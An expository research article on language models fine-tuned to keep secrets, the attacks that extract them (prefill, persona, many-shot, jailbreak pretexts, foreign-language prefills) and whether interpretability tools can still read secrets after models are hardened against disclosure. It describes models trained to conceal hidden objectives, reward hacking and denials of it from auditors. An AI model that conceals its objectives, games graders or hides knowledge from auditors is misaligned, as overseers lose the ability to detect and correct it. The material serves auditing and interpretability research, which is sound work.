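# Resistance to extraction and the internal readability of a language model's secret

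## Models trained to keep a secret, and the tools that read their activations

A secret-keeping model is a language model that researchers have trained to use a fact without stating it. A typical one gives clues to the word "moon" but declines every request to name the word. Researchers build such models to test auditing methods, which are meant to uncover what an AI system has learned but does not report. These methods are hard to judge unless someone already knows the right answer. Some work on the text and aim at disclosure, which means getting the model to write the secret in its output. Others examine activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes as it produces each word.

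Suppose two models are both trained to keep the word "moon" secret. The first reveals the word when an attacker writes the opening of its answer ("My secret is:") and lets it continue. The second has been hardened, meaning trained further to prevent disclosure under questioning or attack, and does not reveal it. If "moon" is equally visible in both models' activations, an auditor has another way to find the word when questioning fails. If hardening also makes the word harder to find in the activations, the auditor loses both methods at once, and success at reading secrets from unhardened models is poor evidence that the same tools will work on hardened ones.

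### What there is to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, that vector has 3,584 entries and passes through 42 layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds it to the current vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and $h_{\ell,t}$ denotes its value after layer $\ell$ at token $t$. The tools below take these vectors, called activations, as input. Every token, including the marker tokens that open the user's and assistant's turns, has one at every layer, so reading a secret requires choosing which layers and tokens to examine. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token.

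Researchers usually add the secret by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a small dataset. Nearly all the models here use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$ up to a scaling factor. These added matrices, called the adapter, are easy to remove. Removing them leaves a model that is identical except for the secret, and several experiments depend on comparing the two.

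### Three families with known secrets

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained three families of models, each with a different kind of secret. Much of the later work uses or adapts these models.

Each Taboo model hides a single word, either "gold", "moon" or "flag". The models are trained on conversations in which the assistant gives hints and the user guesses. The word itself never appears, so the model has to infer what the hints have in common. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design earlier the same year, with 20 models that each hid a different one-token noun. A stronger model wrote the conversations for that study and was instructed never to let the user guess right. Those first models were trained only on hints and rejected guesses.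 The later version added explicit refusals, in which the user demands the word and the assistant declines and offers another clue.

Models in the second family follow an encoded instruction. Each prompt contains an ordinary question and a line of Base64, a standard way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. The encoded instruction can be to answer in Polish, in three sentences or as a telegram. The model learns to obey it and never to reveal or decode it. Because the secret is in the prompt, the weights don't need to store it, and the base model can already decode some Base64 before fine-tuning.

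In the third family, the secret is the user's gender. The training questions are in the first person, and the answers assume the user is a man or a woman without saying so. For example, when asked about daily iron intake, the "female" model recommends 18 mg and the "male" model 8 mg. When a user asks outright what their gender is, the model replies that it cannot tell. Cywiński and colleagues began with 150 such refusals and found that the model then often confused "my gender" with "your gender", so they added 75 examples in which the assistant explains that, as an AI, it has no gender.

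| Family | Base model | Examples introducing the secret | Examples teaching the model to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word (Taboo) | Gemma 2 9B | 300 | 150 |
| Encoded instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | 43,092 | 5,000 |
| User's gender | Gemma 2 9B | 500 | 225 |

A few hundred training examples on one theme can shift a model's activations toward that theme on every prompt. A tool that reads those activations would then succeed for a reason that has little to do with secrets. To prevent this, Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as many turns of unrelated chat as turns introducing the secret. They had skipped this step for the Taboo and gender models in an earlier draft, and they report that the omission made the Taboo models unrealistically easy to read. This difference in training could explain why two studies of "the same" Taboo model disagree.

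A model that refuses to name its secret might not have one, so the researchers also tested whether each family used its secret. For Taboo, they asked the model to think of any word and give one obvious hint, collected 1,000 replies, and had GPT-4 rate from 0 to 100 how clearly each pointed to the trained word. The encoded-instruction model was given 20 instructions absent from its training, and GPT-4.1 rated how well its answers followed them. The gender models answered 400 two-option questions whose right answer depends on the user's sex. In all three cases, the base model scored at or near chance, while the fine-tuned model scored close to a base model given the secret in its prompt, which is about the highest score to expect. The fine-tuned models refuse to reveal their secrets when asked directly, but attacks that write part of the dialogue for the model still extract them from the encoded-instruction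 and gender models.

### Five readers

A reader is any tool that takes activations and returns a guess about what they represent. A secret's readability for a given reader is how well that reader can identify the secret from activations at a stated layer, position and prompt. The reader has to be specified because the five in common use have very different prerequisites.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, built a linear probe, which is an ordinary classifier, for Taboo models based on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They ran each model on about 100 prompts, recorded the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of the reply, and averaged those vectors into one vector $v$. They rescaled each coordinate to zero mean and unit variance, then used logistic regression to learn a matrix $W$ and offsets $b$ such that $\mathrm{softmax}(Wv+b)$ gives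 a probability to each of six labels (five secret words and "no secret"). The probe needs labelled examples of every secret it is to recognise, so it cannot identify any other word. All the examples labelled "moon", in both the training and test sets, came from the same four fine-tuned models. Bersia and Gaintseva point out that the probe may therefore have learned to recognise the model rather than the word.

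The logit lens needs no training at all. Normally only the last layer's vector goes through the output matrix $W_U$. The logit lens sends an earlier one through it:

$$p_{\ell,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell,t})\big)$$

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and $p_{\ell,t}$ gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped computing at layer $\ell$. In the first Taboo study, Cywiński and colleagues applied this to a model whose secret word was "smile" while it was giving hints. The probability of "smile" rose sharply around layers 30 to 37, but the word never appeared in the output. Their automatic version averaged the layer 32 probabilities over the whole reply, removed every token the model had written, and returned the most probable remaining tokens. Over 20 words, the first guess was right 16.5% of the time, and the top five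 guesses contained the word 35% of the time.

Those numbers are modest, given that the logit lens is best suited to secrets one token long. The October study got better results by giving the top 100 tokens to a second, smaller language model, which served as the auditor. On prompts that asked for hints, the auditor identified the word 42% of the time from the hints alone and 84% of the time with the tokens added. When the tokens came instead from the base model, which has no secret, the rate fell to 19%, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuning. The same study tried a similar method that skips the output matrix and lists the tokens whose input vectors lie closest to the activation.

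A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of recurring parts. In its basic form it computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$, a list of thousands of feature strengths of which nearly all are zero, and then rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = W_d f + b_d$. Training keeps $\hat h$ close to $h$ while penalising the number or size of active features. It requires a large stock of activations from ordinary text and no labels, though somebody (usually another language model) must afterwards describe what each feature responds to. Training one is expensive, so Cywiński and colleagues used published autoencoders that others had trained on the base models. For Llama 3.3 70B only layer 50 had one, and that settled which layer they read. Since many features fire on almost everything, they ranked features by

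$$\mathrm{score}(f) = \bar a_f \cdot \log(1/d_f)$$

where $\bar a_f$ is the feature's average strength over the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is the share of general text on which it is active. The auditor received descriptions of the top features, or the tokens most similar to them.

An activation oracle replaces all this apparatus with a question in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took a copy of the model under study and fine-tuned it to accept activations alongside text. The prompt to the oracle states a layer number, then has one placeholder token per activation, then the question. When the oracle processes a placeholder, the program adds the activation $v$ to the oracle's own residual stream $h$ after its second layer, rescaled to the same length:

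$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle then generates an answer in the usual way. It learned from about a million examples of three kinds. In 600,000 of them, it received the activations of a stretch of text and had to predict the words just before or after it. Anyone can produce such examples in bulk from any corpus. Another 336,000 were yes/no questions, such as whether a review was positive. The remaining 64,000 were questions about a conversation whose hidden opening instructions told the assistant to behave a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. Training took about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model.

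This is a base oracle, meaning that all the activations in its training came from the original model, before anyone added a secret. It starts with no exposure to the fine-tuned model and no information about which secrets to expect, as a real auditor would.

The newest of the five, the natural language autoencoder, does without the question as well. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a short text $z$. The reconstructor sees only that text and has to produce the activation again. Both train to reduce the error

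$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

with AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, the verbalizer by reinforcement learning with the negative error as its reward. Started from scratch, the pair tends to drift into gibberish that only the reconstructor can decode. So the researchers first trained both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalised drift during the later training. Beyond those summaries the method needs only generic text, though each autoencoder covers a single layer.

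The method produces explanations that anyone can read, but they often invent details. Broad themes are right more often than specifics, and a claim that recurs in the explanations for neighbouring tokens is more trustworthy than one that appears once. One test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to deny doing so. The explanations of its activations sometimes stated that motive explicitly. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of this model, so, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, its own weights held traces of the secret before it read any activations.

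### What the first oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues tested base oracles on all three families, using prompts that demand the secret and get a harmless reply. For Taboo, they ordered the model to say the word, then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best activation-based method in the October study, which used the logit lens. The oracle scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52% in the October study. A grader judged how similar each answer was to the true instruction. The oracle identified the user's gender 97% of the time, compared with 87% for descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features and 50% for guessing.

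These results are the main reason to expect that a hidden secret can be read, and they are good for a tool with no earlier exposure to fine-tuned models. They are only loosely comparable with the earlier methods' results, since the oracle's Taboo score covers 20 secret words and the 4% covers three. The older methods also passed their findings through a small auditor model that could fail to use them, while the oracle answered directly (with GPT-4.1 trimming its replies on the encoded instruction). A score of 21% is still low for one common noun, even if part of the reason is that a model can refuse without representing the word internally. Feeding the oracle only the marker token that opens the assistant's turn raised the Taboo score noticeably, so some of the shortfall came from the researchers' choice of tokens.

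An oracle may report its own inference rather than something the model had concluded. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the method, warns in its own account that an oracle may be too expressive. A model might have registered several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, and an oracle could draw that conclusion from those facts. With a Taboo model, it could similarly infer "moon" from traces of tides and night skies. A linear probe or a logit lens has much less room to make such inferences, which is a reason to check that different tools agree before concluding that the word itself is present.

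All the models behind these scores had received a fixed amount of training against disclosure, which was 150 refusals for the October Taboo models. Nobody in these experiments increased that amount and read the activations again.

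## What counts as resistance to disclosure

More training against disclosure may help a model keep its secret under some of an auditor's attacks but not others. A model may refuse every direct question and still reveal the secret when it completes a sentence someone else has begun, so a claim of resistance means little without a list of the attacks tested.

For a model $M$ and an attack $a$, let $D_a(M)$ be the disclosure rate, the share of sampled replies in which $M$ states its secret. The model's disclosure profile over a set of attacks $A$ is the full list of these rates. A second model $M'$ is more resistant than $M$, relative to $A$, if

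$$D_a(M') \le D_a(M)\ \text{ for every } a \in A,\ \text{ and } D_a(M') < D_a(M)\ \text{ for at least one.}$$

This definition does not rank every pair of models. Suppose hardening cuts disclosure under direct questions from 30% to 2% but raises it from 1% to 10% when the model writes the user's side of the conversation. Neither version is more resistant, and an average would mostly reflect how many attacks of each type the tester included. Bersia and Gaintseva reported results by prompt type for their hinting and refusing models, sorting replies into leaks, refusals and everything else.

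### The attacks

Direct questioning means asking for the secret outright, and a jailbreak prompt adds a pretext. In some of the test prompts that Cywiński and colleagues wrote for the secret-word models, the user claims to be a system administrator. In others, the user says the game is over or asks for the word in code. A many-shot prompt fills the model's input with invented dialogues in which an assistant gives secrets away, followed by a request for the real one.

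The remaining attacks need more control over the input than a chat window offers. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the opening words of the assistant's reply and the model continues from there. In a persona attack, the auditor has the model write the user's turn, because training on the assistant's replies may not affect what the model writes as another speaker. In text completion, the auditor drops the chat format and has the model continue an ordinary passage, such as a third-person description of the assistant.

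### How hardening works

The simplest form of hardening trains the model on what to write instead of the secret. Cywiński and colleagues used refusals, while *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used rewritten answers. Its models had been trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, and many disclosed them when asked. An automated attacker collected these disclosures using prompts and prefills, and another language model rewrote each reply to remove whatever revealed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues then froze the adapter that carried the behaviour and trained a new one on the rewritten replies, mixed with demonstrations of the behaviour so that the model would not lose it. They then added the two adapters together.

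Refusals and rewritten answers both enter training through the ordinary supervised loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the desired reply, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that token, given the prompt and the earlier reply tokens. In chat training the sum usually covers only the assistant's tokens, as Sheshadri and colleagues specify for the conversations they used to train their models' behaviours. Training can still change the activations at the user's tokens, because the model uses those activations to predict the assistant's tokens and the error signal flows back through them.

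This loss is computed without any disclosing replies, but it still discourages them. Let $s_v$ be the model's score for vocabulary token $v$ at some position, and $p_v$ the resulting probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to $s_v$ is $p_v - 1$ for the token in the training reply and $p_v$ for every other token. Each training step therefore lowers the score of every token that the reply did not use, and lowers it most for those to which the model gave the highest probability. If the model was about to write "gold" and the training reply has a different token, the step lowers the score of "gold" the most.

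Preference training goes further and includes the disclosing replies as examples of what not to write. Sheshadri and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed for feedback that labels each answer simply as desirable or undesirable. In hardening, the rewritten replies are desirable and the original confessions undesirable. The objective is to minimise

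$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

with

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad z_0=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\big)$$

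The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training examples, each a prompt $x$ with a complete reply $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally from just before this stage of training, so $r_\theta$ measures how much the reply's probability has changed since then, and is positive if it rose and negative if it fell. The function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it flattens out. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count. The term $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies to the example, and it only keeps the loss from going negative.

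The reference point $z_0$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the frozen copy, taken over the replies $y'$ that the model might give. It measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the copy. Computing it exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with replies to other prompts in the same batch. They also treat it as a constant when computing gradients. A desirable reply scores well only if its probability has risen by more than the general drift, so changes that affect all replies alike do little to improve the score.

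The penalty on a confession fades as $\sigma$ flattens. With $\beta = 0.1$ (the value in AuditBench), $z_0 = 0$ and $\lambda_U = 1$, the slope of $\sigma$ is 0.25 at the start of training, where $r_\theta = 0$. The slope falls to about 0.10 once the whole confession is $e^{20}$ times less likely than under the frozen copy. At $e^{50}$ it is below 0.01, and from then on the example hardly affects training. These factors are products over all the tokens in the reply, so in a confession of 200 tokens, $e^{50}$ means that the average token has become only about 22% less likely.

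KTO's training signal applies to every token of a confession, including the harmless ones. It makes the confession less likely and its rewritten version more likely. If the two share an opening, these effects roughly cancel there, so training should mostly change the tokens after the two diverge. Models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained not to confess using KTO confessed less often than those trained with supervised training alone.

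### How far the concealment reached

Cywiński and colleagues tried these attacks on their three model families. A small auditor model received the original refusal and one reply obtained by the attack, then guessed the secret. The table gives the auditor's scores as percentages.

| Extra evidence given to the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reply to the direct request only) | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
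| Many-shot prompt | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Prefill attack | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Persona attack | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

These are not quite disclosure rates. The instruction column is a similarity score for the best of five guesses, and chance on gender is 50%. But the jumps are so large that the scoring can't explain them. Concealment that survived direct requests and many-shot prompts gave way almost completely when the auditor wrote the first few words of the reply or moved the model into the user's turn. (Many-shot attacks usually work better with longer inputs, and the Gemma models accept only about 8,000 tokens, so that row may understate them.)

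The training data may explain this. Every example that trains the gender model to hide its secret is a question followed by a reply that refuses from its first words. Supervised training on these examples teaches the model to begin with a refusal and to continue a refusal it has begun. None of them shows a reply that starts to comply and then stops, which is what the model would have to produce to keep the secret after a prefill. The training doesn't cover writing the user's turn either, because no hiding example asks the model to do that.

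With the encoded instruction, another possible explanation is that a prefill only restored the base model's own ability to decode Base64, which the refusals had hidden.

Prefill attacks can differ greatly in strength. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings per family on a separate validation set and kept the best. On the gender models, the ten scored between 45%, no better than guessing, and 88%. All ten scored 98% or more for the encoded instruction and zero for the secret word. An auditor who had tried only a weak opening on a gender model would have called it resistant. A disclosure profile should therefore report how many versions of each attack the tester tried and whether the rate is for the best one.

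The secret-word models look far more resistant, although they had the fewest hiding examples of the three families. So the number of refusals in training is a poor guide to resistance. But the failed prefills make this result less impressive. When Cywiński and colleagues sampled 1,000 prefilled completions from the model whose word was "gold", it rarely refused. It usually continued the opening but named the wrong word, often "secret". It sometimes gave the right word in another language, so they tested 20 languages. Asking for the word in another language failed by itself because the model kept refusing, but combining this with a prefilled reply raised the success rate drastically.

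They hypothesize that fine-tuning suppressed the English token "gold" but not the concept or its translations. The supervised loss could explain this. During training on hints, "gold" often becomes a likely next token where the training reply has some other phrase, and the loss lowers its score each time. The Spanish "oro" is never likely in an English conversation, so its score isn't lowered this way. The logit-lens result for "smile", which rose in the later layers but never reached the output, is also consistent with this hypothesis.

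The concealment was narrow in all three families, but in different ways. For gender and the encoded instruction, it depended on who was speaking and how the reply began. For the secret word, the model had an extra barrier to producing a single token, the one that the attacks tried to elicit and the scoring checked for. The 4.3% measures resistance to disclosure only in English. A model that names the wrong word in English and the right one in Spanish has not learned to keep secrets in general, so we can infer little from its readability about models that have.

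### Concealment and the assistant's role

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a model with a much more elaborate secret. The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, about 52 fictional flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of the flaws. The resulting model tends to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when users would not want it, and this objective is its secret. Another of the fictional flaws was that reward models give low scores to any answer that admits to such flaws, which made concealment part of the objective.

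This was not enough to stop the model from discussing the flaws, so Marks and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make it more resistant. A quarter of the prompts were attacks written by another model, many of them with prefills, and the rest were ordinary questions. They rewarded the model for exploiting the flaws and heavily penalized it for mentioning anything related to them. On new attacks, the share of replies that discussed the flaws fell from about 40% to 3%.

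Prefills still worked to some degree, although the training had included them. With one successful prefill, 11% of replies mentioned reward models or the training method built on them, and another 23% mentioned AI training in some other way. Marks and colleagues then tested speakers other than the assistant. They had the model write both sides of 900 conversations about its goals. The simulated user revealed information about the flaws in 11 of them (1.2%), while the assistant did so in 0.2%. Text completion revealed such information more often, in 57 of 500 passages (11.4%).

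These numbers fit the idea that the concealment is tied to the assistant's role, but the persona result is weak evidence for it. Given an empty prompt, the model wrote about the flaws in 2.4% of samples, more often than when it simulated the user. Its training included over half a million synthetic documents about the flaws, and some of that text comes out when the model writes freely. The assistant's rate of 0.2% is stronger evidence because it is well below the empty-prompt rate.

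Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B and got a different result. (A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study.) The team hardened the model with direct preference optimisation, which is related to KTO but needs pairs of replies. For each attack used in training, they paired a reply that revealed the objective with one that concealed it, and trained the model to prefer the concealing reply. Before hardening, persona attacks and text completion both exposed the objective. Afterwards they almost never did, even though the hardening had used neither.

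The two studies' results are compatible for persona attacks but not for text-completion attacks. The replication drew 100 samples for each and found no disclosures. If the true rate under persona attacks were the 1.2% that Marks and colleagues measured, 100 samples would contain no disclosures about three times in ten. At the 11.4% they measured for text completion, the chance of finding none is less than one in 100,000. The replication found none there even though it omitted the marker that Marks and colleagues had put at the head of each synthetic document to guard against leaks in free text.

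Some training runs therefore produce concealment tied to the assistant's role, while others produce concealment that extends to every speaker. The two studies differ in base model, training method and attack data, so their results don't show which of these causes the difference. The distinction matters for reading activations because training a model to conceal its secret only when speaking as the assistant may leave the rest of its processing unchanged, while training that makes it conceal the secret as every speaker has probably changed more. Persona attacks are an easy way for a tester to tell which kind of model they have.

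### Three hard cases

A model that does not know the secret never discloses it, so it would pass any set of attacks. The definition must therefore require that the model demonstrably uses the secret after hardening. Testing before is not enough, because the hardening itself might erase the knowledge. Disclosure and readability would then both fall, and a tester would report that a hidden secret had become unreadable when no secret was left. Marks and colleagues have good evidence against such erasure in their model, whose rate of exploiting the trained flaws rose slightly, from 33% to 37%, during the reinforcement learning that taught it to hide its objective. The rate also held up through hardening in the replication. Cywiński and colleagues tested use in models with a single round of training, so anyone who hardens those models further has to run the tests again.

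A model that refuses every request also gets a perfect score for resisting disclosure. Its secret may well be intact, but a test of whether it uses the secret would fail if it relied on the model's replies. The model would refuse a request for a recipe as firmly as a request for the secret, so its refusals are not evidence of secret-keeping. Degraded models raise a similar problem, because an incoherent model does not disclose much either. Marks and colleagues stopped their reinforcement learning after 100 steps because longer training made the replies increasingly incoherent. Both problems can be addressed by reporting performance on ordinary requests beside the disclosure profile and comparing only models that still do their normal work. Even then, refusals are a bad place to look for the secret, because a model can refuse without representing it, whether or not the model has been hardened.

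The last case is a model that never says the word but gives it away in its hints. The secret-word models do this by design, and the small auditor guessed the word from hints alone 42% of the time. By the definition above this is not disclosure, because the auditor had to infer a word the model had not stated. Replying "oro" is disclosure, because it states the word in Spanish. So is spelling the word out or encoding it, although a program that searches replies for the string "gold" would miss all of these. Hints need a second measure, the rate at which a named guesser recovers the secret from replies that do not state it. That rate depends on the guesser as much as on the model. The 42% came from a model with 4 billion parameters that saw a single exchange, and Cywiński and colleagues concede that a person or a capable model could uncover their secrets through longer conversation.

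## Equally readable, moved or weakened: how to tell the three apart

Disclosure rates measure what a model writes. To learn how hardening affects the secret inside the model, researchers need a similar measure for activations, one that works for tools as different as a linear probe and an activation oracle. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides one. Its motivating example is an encrypted message, which in classical information theory carries as much information about the sender's plans as the original text, because unlimited computing power could decrypt it. In practice, an eavesdropper without the key learns almost nothing. The paper therefore defines information relative to a class of readers $\mathcal V$, the set of prediction rules that the observer can apply.

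For a secret $Y$ and activations $X$, the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

with

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big],\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that reader $f$ gives to the true secret $y$ after receiving the activations $x$, and $f[\varnothing](y)$ is the probability it gives without them. The penalty for giving the true secret probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is zero for certainty, 1 bit for 50% and 3.3 bits for 10%. The $\inf$ is the lowest average penalty any reader in the class can reach. So $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the uncertainty without the activations, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty with them, and the difference is how much the activations help the best reader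 in the class.

Measuring readability requires a secret that varies. A single Taboo model always hides the same word, so there is no uncertainty to reduce. The secret can vary across a collection of models that hide different words, or from prompt to prompt, as the encoded instruction does.

The way someone questions an oracle is also part of the reader. Torrielli (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on secret-word models. All four were most accurate when they scored a list of candidate words. Switching between a list and free answers could therefore look like a change in the model.

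### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers train 200 models, half to hide "moon" and half to hide "flag". Without activations, a reader does best by giving each word a probability of 50%, so $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is 1 bit. With activations from layer 18, a linear probe gives one word a probability of 90% for each model, and that word is correct for 90% of the models. The probe's average penalty is $0.9\times0.152+0.1\times3.322\approx0.47$ bits, so it recovers about 0.53 bits.

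The researchers then harden all 200 models and apply the same probe, which is now right 70% of the time. If its confidence were also 70%, the average penalty would be 0.88 bits, leaving about 0.12 bits recovered. Accuracy has fallen by 20 points and usable information by more than three quarters. But the probe's confidence is still 90%, which raises the penalty to 1.10 bits, worse than ignoring the activations. The researchers should therefore readjust its confidence before they compare the two scores, or they will count overconfidence as lost information.

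The fall to 70% could mean that the secret has moved, weakened or both, so they train new probes on the hardened models at every layer and token position. If a probe at layer 24 gets back to 90%, the secret has moved. If no probe does, it has weakened, at least for linear probes. With a best score of 80% (0.28 bits), for example, the secret would be weaker, though part of the original loss may still have come from a move.

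Let $S$ be the set of layers and positions that the researchers try. Let $b$ be the most usable information they can find anywhere in $S$ before hardening, and $b'$ the most they can find afterwards. Let $r'$ be the amount that the original best reader, with only its confidence readjusted, recovers from the hardened models at its original layer and position. The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for differences between repeated training runs.

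| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Equally readable | $r' \ge b-\varepsilon$ |
| Moved | $r' < b-\varepsilon$ and $b' \ge b-\varepsilon$ |
| Weakened | $b' < b-\varepsilon$ |

A secret can also stay in the same place but be encoded in a different direction. If the old probe fails at layer 18 but a new one gets back to 90%, the hardened models still encode the word there, in a different way. In the table, this also counts as moving because the remedy is the same.

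Researchers can retrain a probe, but auditors usually can't, because retraining requires hardened models whose secrets are already known. An auditor with only one suspicious model may therefore be as unable to read a secret that has moved as one that has weakened. An auditor who has a base oracle can at least feed it activations from other layers and tokens.

If researchers search 40 layers, the best of the 40 noisy scores will look good partly by luck. They should choose the layer on one set of models, report the score on another, and search as many layers before hardening as after.

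A secret is always "weakened" relative to a class of readers, and a larger class may still find it. But Xu and colleagues show that estimates for complex classes need more data to be reliable. For a secret word, the amount of data depends mostly on the number of models, because a thousand prompts to one model still provide only one example of a hidden word.

### Present, separable, stated and used

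Hardening may change one aspect of readability without changing others. A secret is present if the activations depend on it at all, so that a reader with unlimited computing power could extract something about it. It is separable if a probe of a stated kind, usually linear, can distinguish it from the alternatives. It is stated if a reader that answers in words names it, and used if changing the activations that encode it changes what the model does. A secret that is separable or used must also be present, but otherwise none of these properties implies another.

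The encrypted message is present but not separable. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a less artificial case, a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes made many errors, while small neural-network probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Linear probes later succeeded too, once researchers labelled the pieces relative to the player whose turn it was. Researchers who had stopped at the first linear probes might have concluded that the model did not represent the board.

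A variable can also be present and separable while the model makes little use of it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth. Deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy, but blocking attention from each closing bracket to the bracket it had to match reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Further tests suggested that the attention mechanism does draw on the depth and distance information, so "unused" may be too strong. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap between readability and use with a probe for true and false statements in a language model. The internal features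 most aligned with the probe were much less likely to flip the model's behaviour than features chosen partly for how strongly they were active.

The reverse also happens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined function vectors, which make a model perform a particular task when added to its activations. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, the vector worked at layers where the logit lens could not read the answer. A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of those ten, and every reader failed on the other five. If hardening had this effect on a secret, a model could keep giving good hints even though the usual tools could no longer read its word.

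Readers that answer in words can miss information that a probe finds. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, to see when the hint changed their choice. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the natural language autoencoders' explanations of those activations never mentioned it.

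Such readers can also output information that is absent from the model they are reading. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained only the reader, not the model it was reading, on biographies of invented people. When they passed those people's names through the model and questioned the reader about the model's activations, the reader gave the right favourite game up to 50% of the time, using facts stored in its own weights.

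### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two models that differ in hardening usually differ in other ways too, and several of those differences affect readability by themselves.

The hardened and unhardened models being compared should have the same secret and the same base model. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments, "leaf" ranked lower than "book" in a base oracle's output scores under every type of prompt, for both hinting and refusing models. In a comparison between a hardened "leaf" model and an unhardened "book" model, the difficulty of the word would therefore look like an effect of the hardening. Oracles and autoencoders are also built for one base model, so changing the base model means changing the tool used to read the secret.

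Matching the amount of training is harder, because hardening is extra training. Any further fine-tuning may shift the activations enough to make a fixed probe less accurate, whatever the training data contain. A useful control would be a third set of models trained for the same number of extra steps on conversations unrelated to the secret. If the probe does as badly on these models as on the hardened ones, concealment is not the cause.

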